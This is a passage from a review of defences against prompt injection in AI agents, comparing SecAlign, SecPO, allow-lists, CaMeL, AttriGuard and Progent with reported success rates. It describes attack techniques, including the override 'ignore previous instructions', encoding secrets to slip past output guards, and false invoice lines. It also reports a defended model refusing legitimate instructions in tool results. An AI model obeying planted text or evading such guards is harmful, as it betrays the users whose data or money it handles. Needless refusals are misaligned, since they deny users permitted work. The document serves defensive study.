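Two experiments that tested SecAlign on reworded attacks seem to show how much the coverage of attacks in training can help. Rahman and Kim used the reworded pages that had often made GPT-4o leak a secret. Russinovich used the argument-changing attacks that had often got past CounterSteer, and counted the defence as failing on a sample if any of 24 wordings worked.

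| | Rahman and Kim | Russinovich |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
| SecAlign's training data | General text tasks | Tool-use samples, with every framing used in the test |
| Attacker's aim | Leak a secret | Change a value in a tool call |
| Success with no defence | 21.2% of trials | 18 of 18 samples |
| Success with SecAlign | 32.5% of trials | 1 of 18 samples |

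In the first experiment, SecAlign showed no sign of helping against requests disguised as routine text. The SecAlign model followed them more often than the undefended model did, although with 80 trials each the difference could easily be chance. To check that the defence was working, Rahman and Kim also tried a standard override, "ignore previous instructions". The undefended model obeyed it in all 20 trials and the SecAlign model in none.

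In the second, the attack success rate over all attempts fell from 70.8% to 0.2%. The one remaining success was doubtful because the model quoted the planted text in an email but did not adopt the attacker's value.

The two experiments used different models, tasks and kinds of attack, so comparing them does not establish that broader training made the difference. Russinovich's training data also came from the same pool of tasks as the test. He kept the test samples and their exact injection wordings out of training, but he did not exclude their framings. His result shows that training can close a gap the developer already knows about. To find out whether it also closes unknown gaps, someone would need to train two copies of the same model, one with a particular family of framings and one without it, and test both on that family.

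### The cost to ordinary work

In the PIPETTE study, fine-tuning gave lower attack success rates than reinforcement learning in every comparison, but it reduced performance on ordinary tasks more. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on RL-Hammer's attacks cut its benign utility on AgentDojo from 40.2% to 15.5%, so it probably resisted some attacks only because it could no longer do much. Fine-tuning it on PIPETTE's attacks cut benign utility to 29.9%. The complete PIPETTE method avoided this loss. Llama scored 41.2% after training, and Qwen3-4B rose from 61.9% to 65.0%.

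SecPO also had little effect on the usual measures of utility. Qwen3.6-27B completed 89.7% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks before training and 90.7% after. Its score on AgentDyn, where agents often have to change their plans because of what they read, stayed at 71.7%. Russinovich's SecAlign model kept 90.4% of the original model's utility. It failed six tasks, two of them because it refused to follow legitimate instructions in tool results.

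These scores do not directly show whether a model still handles instruction-like text correctly when that text is part of the work. An agent translating a supplier's contract, for instance, has to translate the sentences that tell someone to do something. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, June 2026) measures this with 1,168 tests. In one, the model has to list the universities mentioned in a document, and the planted text is a question about which state another university is in. A model that obeys the planted text names the state, one that treats it as data adds the university to the list, and one that ignores it leaves the university out.

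Security in this study is the share of tests in which the model did not answer the planted question, and fidelity is the share in which it did not ignore the planted text.

| Model | Security | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% |

SecAlign almost stopped both models from obeying the planted questions, but it also made them leave out more text that they should have kept. None of the 48 configurations in the study did well on both measures. Claude Opus 4.6, with no added defence, scored 85.2% on security and 67.7% on fidelity, so the problem also occurs in models without the extra training. The fidelity figures may even be too high, because the study does not count a refusal or an incoherent answer as ignoring the text.

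Hermon and colleagues did not test PIPETTE or SecPO. SecPO may well have the same drawback, because it trains the model towards the response the original model gave when the injection was absent, and so teaches it to respond as though the planted text weren't there. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on their data learns to disregard injected text rather than process it as data, and they suggest that different training data could help the model process it.

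### Whether the boundary has only moved

The case for training on more varied attacks is that the benefits extend well beyond the training examples. SecPO's injections came from one kind of automated search on text tasks, yet training on them protected a larger model on agent tasks against other attackers. An adaptive attacker that wrote instructions on pictures succeeded in 77% to 100% of cases against Meta-SecAlign and in none against SecPO. SecPO's training attacks were all text, so memorising wordings could not alone have produced this result.

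But an unfamiliar attacker may still use a family of attacks that appeared in training. SecPO's training attacks came from a search that uses a language model to rewrite injections in response to feedback. Two of the three attackers in its text tests also use this method, so they may well arrive at similar techniques. Likewise, PIPETTE's collection got its coverage score on the chat-format attack because it contained techniques that explain that attack. Neither study removed all injections disguised as routine steps from the training data and then tested on them.

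Chen and colleagues examined 147 attacks that succeeded against SecPO, 7 from AgentDojo and 140 from DTaP, and found that the injections often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step of the user's task. In one case, the user asked the agent to repair a software environment. According to the project's README, the tests would pass only if the agent also wrote and ran an unrelated piece of code. The agent repaired the environment and ran the code. The agent completed the user's task in 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, so in those cases the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

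Attacks on the model succeeded 12.3% of the time in the 481 DTaP cases where the injection was close in meaning to the user's task, about twice the rate in the other cases. The rate for Meta-SecAlign on the same 481 cases was 55.1%, so training had helped a great deal with this kind of attack too. The training data also included at least one injection with a similar disguise, an example printed by Chen and colleagues that presents the attacker's request as a required final check. More examples like it may reduce the remaining failures, but the model still has to follow the required steps in genuine READMEs.

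SecPO's definition of the problem avoids this conflict because it excludes cases in which the agent should follow instructions in the data to serve the user's request. Chen and colleagues call reliable behaviour in such cases an open problem. They also expect attackers to rely more on misleading information, such as a false bug report, and note that it is hard even to specify what a model should do when the same information could deceive a person.

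AutoDojo's adaptive attacker succeeded against Russinovich's SecAlign model only 16.0% of the time overall, but all of those successes were in the banking application, where the rate was 47%. The users there had told the agent to pay what a document said, and the attack that worked was a false line on a bill. Training on more such bills could help only if something else in the agent's input, such as a purchase order, shows that the charge is false.

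## Defences that do not depend on recognising the wording

A retrained model will still sometimes misjudge the text on the clerk's invoice, so the company can also limit what the agent can do after a mistake. Suppose the agent's email tool sends messages only to staff and to the contact addresses of current suppliers. A planted note might lead the agent to try to email the supplier list to a stranger, but the tool would block the message. Rewording the note would not help the attacker, because the tool checks the recipient's address, not the note.

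An allow-list lets the agent send data only to a fixed set of destinations. A filter bases its decision on the planted text, so an attacker can look for a wording that the filter classifies as harmless. An allow-list instead checks the destination the agent chooses after reading that text. Because the attacker controls the text but not the list, no wording can send data to a destination outside the list.

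Data can still go to the wrong destination within *A*. If the attacker is a current supplier, a note asking for the list to be sent to that supplier's usual address would pass the check.

### Checking the destination instead of the content

Moving a check from the agent's input to its output is not enough if the check still has to recognise something. Like a filter trained on override phrases, it can miss forms its designers did not anticipate. Rahman and Kim tested a guard that searched outgoing requests for the secret and blocked any that would send it to an untrusted address. In some attacks, the planted text told GPT-4o to disguise the secret with a simple encoding. Across the plain secret and five encodings, attacks succeeded 56.7% of the time without the guard and 50.0% with it. A second guard decoded those five encodings before searching, and no attack got through. But when they tried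 three new encodings, a letter-substitution cipher got past the second guard every time. The other two never produced a leak, even without a guard.

An allow-list avoids this problem because it does not check what the request contains. The table compares it with other defences on an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B, using the pages that disguise the leak as routine text.

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
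| None | 21.2% |
| Web page in a separate input section | 38.8% |
| SecAlign | 32.5% |
| Destination allow-list | 0% |
| Separate planner and reader | 0% |

Rahman and Kim caution against ranking the top three rows, each of which comes from a single run. The comparison counted a leak only when the secret left in a request to an untrusted address. The allow-list blocks every such request, so its leak rate had to be 0%. It would not stop the agent from printing the secret in its reply.

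### Separating the planner from the reader

The defence in the last row of the table splits the agent into a planner and a reader. The planner receives the user's request, holds the secret and makes the tool calls, but never receives the web page. The reader summarises the page without access to the secret. A planted instruction can therefore spoil the summary, but it cannot make the reader reveal the secret.

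The design guarantees the 0% only for the reader. The planner is still a language model with access to the secret, and the design does not prevent it from making mistakes. Rahman and Kim mention one slip by the planner in 100 runs, although they count no leaks in their totals.

The split kept 90% of the agent's utility, meaning nine out of ten summaries of clean pages named the page's main subjects. The test was small, and the task was favourable because the planner didn't need any information from the page. The clerk's planner can't pay an invoice without an account number and an amount, so some information must pass from the reader to the payment tool, and an attacker can try to corrupt it.

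### How CaMeL tracks where values come from

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, combines the split with a record of where each piece of information came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Applied to the clerk's request, the steps are:

1. A privileged model reads the request but no outside text. It writes a plan as a short program, which might open the invoice, extract the account number and amount, and make the payment.
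2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs something from the invoice, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return the requested values.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with who may read it. Values derived from other values keep their tags.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

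A planted note can't add an email to this plan, because the model that wrote the plan never received the note, but it can still change a value the plan uses. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, the plan reads a message channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address there and sends Bob the time of a meeting. An attacker who can post in the channel might substitute another address. *The LLMbda Calculus*, a formal model of AI agents (2026), includes a similar plan, in which the extracted address still has its untrusted label when it reaches the email tool, so a policy can block sensitive information from being sent to that address. The clerk's company could likewise require account numbers to come from its own supplier records, and the plan would look the number up instead of taking it from the invoice.

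*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that outside text can influence which of the plan's branches the interpreter follows, but can't add a new one. For example, if the plan pays overdue invoices today and schedules the rest, a false due date can bring a payment forward. Preventing this requires a policy on the date in addition to the plan.

They also found that the guarantee can fail when agents pass work to each other. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent got job applicants' details from a database agent, then asked a notification agent to send a colleague a summary. The coordinator's message included an instruction planted in the database. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it planned an extra email to an outside address. All three agents were running CaMeL, and each followed its own plan.

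Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by making agents pass outside text separately from instructions. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attack success averaged 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with the separate channel. Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without any added defence, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, so these attacks provide little evidence of how much CaMeL helps the newest models.

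### Testing what caused an action

A fixed plan suits tasks whose steps are known in advance. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard* (a different team from PIPETTE's), let the agent read everything and plan as it goes, but test each tool call before it runs. They want to know whether the user's request would have led to the call anyway or whether outside text caused it. For a proposed call *c*, they define the influence of the outside text as

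log *p*(*c* | *H*) − log *p*(*c* | *H*₀).

Here *H* is everything the agent has read, and *H*₀ is the same material with the outside text's facts intact but its power to direct the agent removed. A large difference means the outside text was steering the agent towards the call.

Nobody can construct *H*₀ exactly, and commercial models often do not expose the probabilities, so AttriGuard uses an approximation. A language model rewrites the outside text, turning structured data into prose and commands to the reader into reports of what the text says. A stricter setting also weakens any reasons the text gives for acting. AttriGuard then reruns the agent's latest step on the rewritten text. It keeps the record of earlier actions unchanged, because two fully separate runs could differ for harmless reasons. If the agent proposes the same tool call again, AttriGuard allows it. If the agent no longer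 uses that tool, AttriGuard blocks the original call. If the agent uses the tool with different arguments, another language model checks whether the original call fits the user's request.

On AgentDojo, AttriGuard cut attack success to 0% for four fixed templates on all four models tested. An adaptive attacker with 200 attempts at each of 61 cases succeeded in four cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash (6.6%) and six on Llama 3.3 70B (9.8%). Against the best of the other defences in that test, the attacker succeeded in 29.5% of cases on Gemini and 24.6% on Llama.

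All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. An agent could reasonably visit a site to find out more for its user, so the attacker could drop the command and hint that the site had useful information. The agent then proposed the visit in both runs. He and colleagues also excluded cases of pure delegated authority.

AttriGuard therefore still depends on models' judgement to rewrite the text and compare the calls. When the rewriting was milder, 12.2% of attacks from one fixed template succeeded on GPT-4.1-mini. AttriGuard would probably also miss an invoice that states the wrong account number, because the rewriting is supposed to preserve facts, so the agent would propose the same payment from both the original and the rewritten text.

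*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) describes another check of this kind, in which a language model removes from tool calls any information the user's task doesn't need. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the check reduced attack success from 57.7% to 18.2%. Benign utility also fell, from 83.0% to 70.0%, because the model sometimes removed details the task needed.

### Attacks that keep the tool and change the value

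The refund disputes and office tasks in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark are a hard test for defences that limit an agent's actions, because the attacker wants the agent to do its normal job but with a wrong value. The table gives averages for five models over all the attacks, including some that combined several kinds of argument.

| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
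| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| User's request repeated | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT's isolator | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| Isolator plus plan checks | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| ARGUS | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent's rules about which tools and details a task should need made a difference so small that it could be due to chance. In the refund case, the agent has to issue a refund even without an attack, so a rule that permits the refund tool also permits the attack. A rule about the amount could stop it, but the correct amount is in an order record that the agent has not yet read when Progent first writes its rules. Progent blocked five of the 64 calls GLM-5 attempted with the attacker's value, and three of the 52 Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted. None of those blocks came from its list of permitted tools.

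*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from Progent's developers, who reported that attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. Many AgentDojo attacks need an action that doesn't belong in the user's task, and Progent is good at blocking such actions. Its score therefore depends on how many attacks need one, much as a filter's recall depends on how many attacks contain the surface cue it detects.

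DRIFT's isolator did better overall, but mainly against attacks that stated a goal, which succeeded 2.4% of the time. As reported earlier, attacks that reinterpreted figures succeeded 9.5% of the time, and those that misstated facts 12.1%. A false figure in a dispute looks like the other evidence, so the isolator has less to recognise. Combining the isolator with checks on the agent's plan did not reduce attack success, and the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks. ARGUS, which requires apparently sound evidence for each action that changes something, was also less effective than the isolator alone.

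CaMeL is the only defence in the table that handled every kind of attack about equally well, with attacks succeeding 1.0% to 1.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues had written policies that required important details, such as a recipient or an amount, to come from trusted fields, which directly addresses attacks that change those values. But the agents completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks, so some attacks probably failed because the agents did not get far enough to do harm.

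### What the limits cost

An allow-list also blocks legitimate destinations that are not on it. The clerk's agent could not reply to a new supplier until someone had added the address, and a company that regularly deals with new contacts would have to make its list very broad or keep interrupting its staff to add addresses. Rahman and Kim did not measure how often real work involves a fixed set of destinations.

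CaMeL's restrictions do not depend on a model spotting the attack, but they make it harder for the agent to change its approach in response to what it reads. In He and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL lowered benign utility from 57.6% to 38.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 59.8% to 37.0% with Llama 3.3 70B. The loss depends heavily on the underlying model and how well it can program. *CapLite* (2026) describes a simple messaging task on which Qwen3-1.7B made 30 model calls under CaMeL without running any tools, while Granite-4.2-8B produced no program at all. On a set of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues measured an average loss of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

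CaMeL is also slow. In He and colleagues' tests with Gemini under attack, the average task took 165 seconds with CaMeL, 32 with AttriGuard and 11 with no defence. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes the delay to writing the program, rewriting it after errors and making extra calls to the quarantined model. *CaMeLoT* avoids some wasted work by checking the plan against certain rules before anything runs, but it treats loops so cautiously that it can reject safe plans.

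These defences also take engineering work. The privileged model writes code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to document the exact format of every tool's results. Someone also has to write the policies and label which sources are trusted. Narisetty and colleagues point out that these labels can be wrong from the start. If the clerk pastes text from a supplier's email into the request, a system that treats all user input as trusted will trust the supplier's text too. Progent needs less rebuilding because it can sit between an existing agent and its tools.

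### Combining limits with learned defences

Limits on actions and trained resistance tend to miss different attacks, so a company can benefit from using both. Progent blocked few of the calls with changed values, while Russinovich's retrained SecAlign model stopped almost all such changes in one test. The same model still acted on false lines on bills in AutoDojo's banking tasks. A list of approved accounts would block any resulting payment to an account that wasn't on it.

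The benefit of limiting a trained model's actions is easy to overestimate. Suppose the model follows 10% of injections and the company's limits block 80% of the resulting harmful actions. If the two defences fail independently, 2% of attacks succeed. But an attacker who knows the limits will request only permitted actions, so the success rate returns to 10%, or higher if those requests look more like the user's task. The limits still cap the damage. The attacker may be able to inflate a payment to a known supplier but not send the money to a stranger, and requiring human approval for payments above a set amount would reduce the possible loss further.

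Narisetty and colleagues argue that learned defences are useful as one layer but cannot guarantee security. They also warn that researchers have tested limits on actions mostly with fixed attacks, which overstated the strength of many filters and trained models. In their trial of Progent with Qwen2.5-7B on AgentDojo, average attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a handwritten attack designed with Progent in mind did no better, at 2.6%. The result is encouraging but covers only one small model and one attack template. None of these studies tested a trained model and strict limits together against an attacker who had adapted to both.
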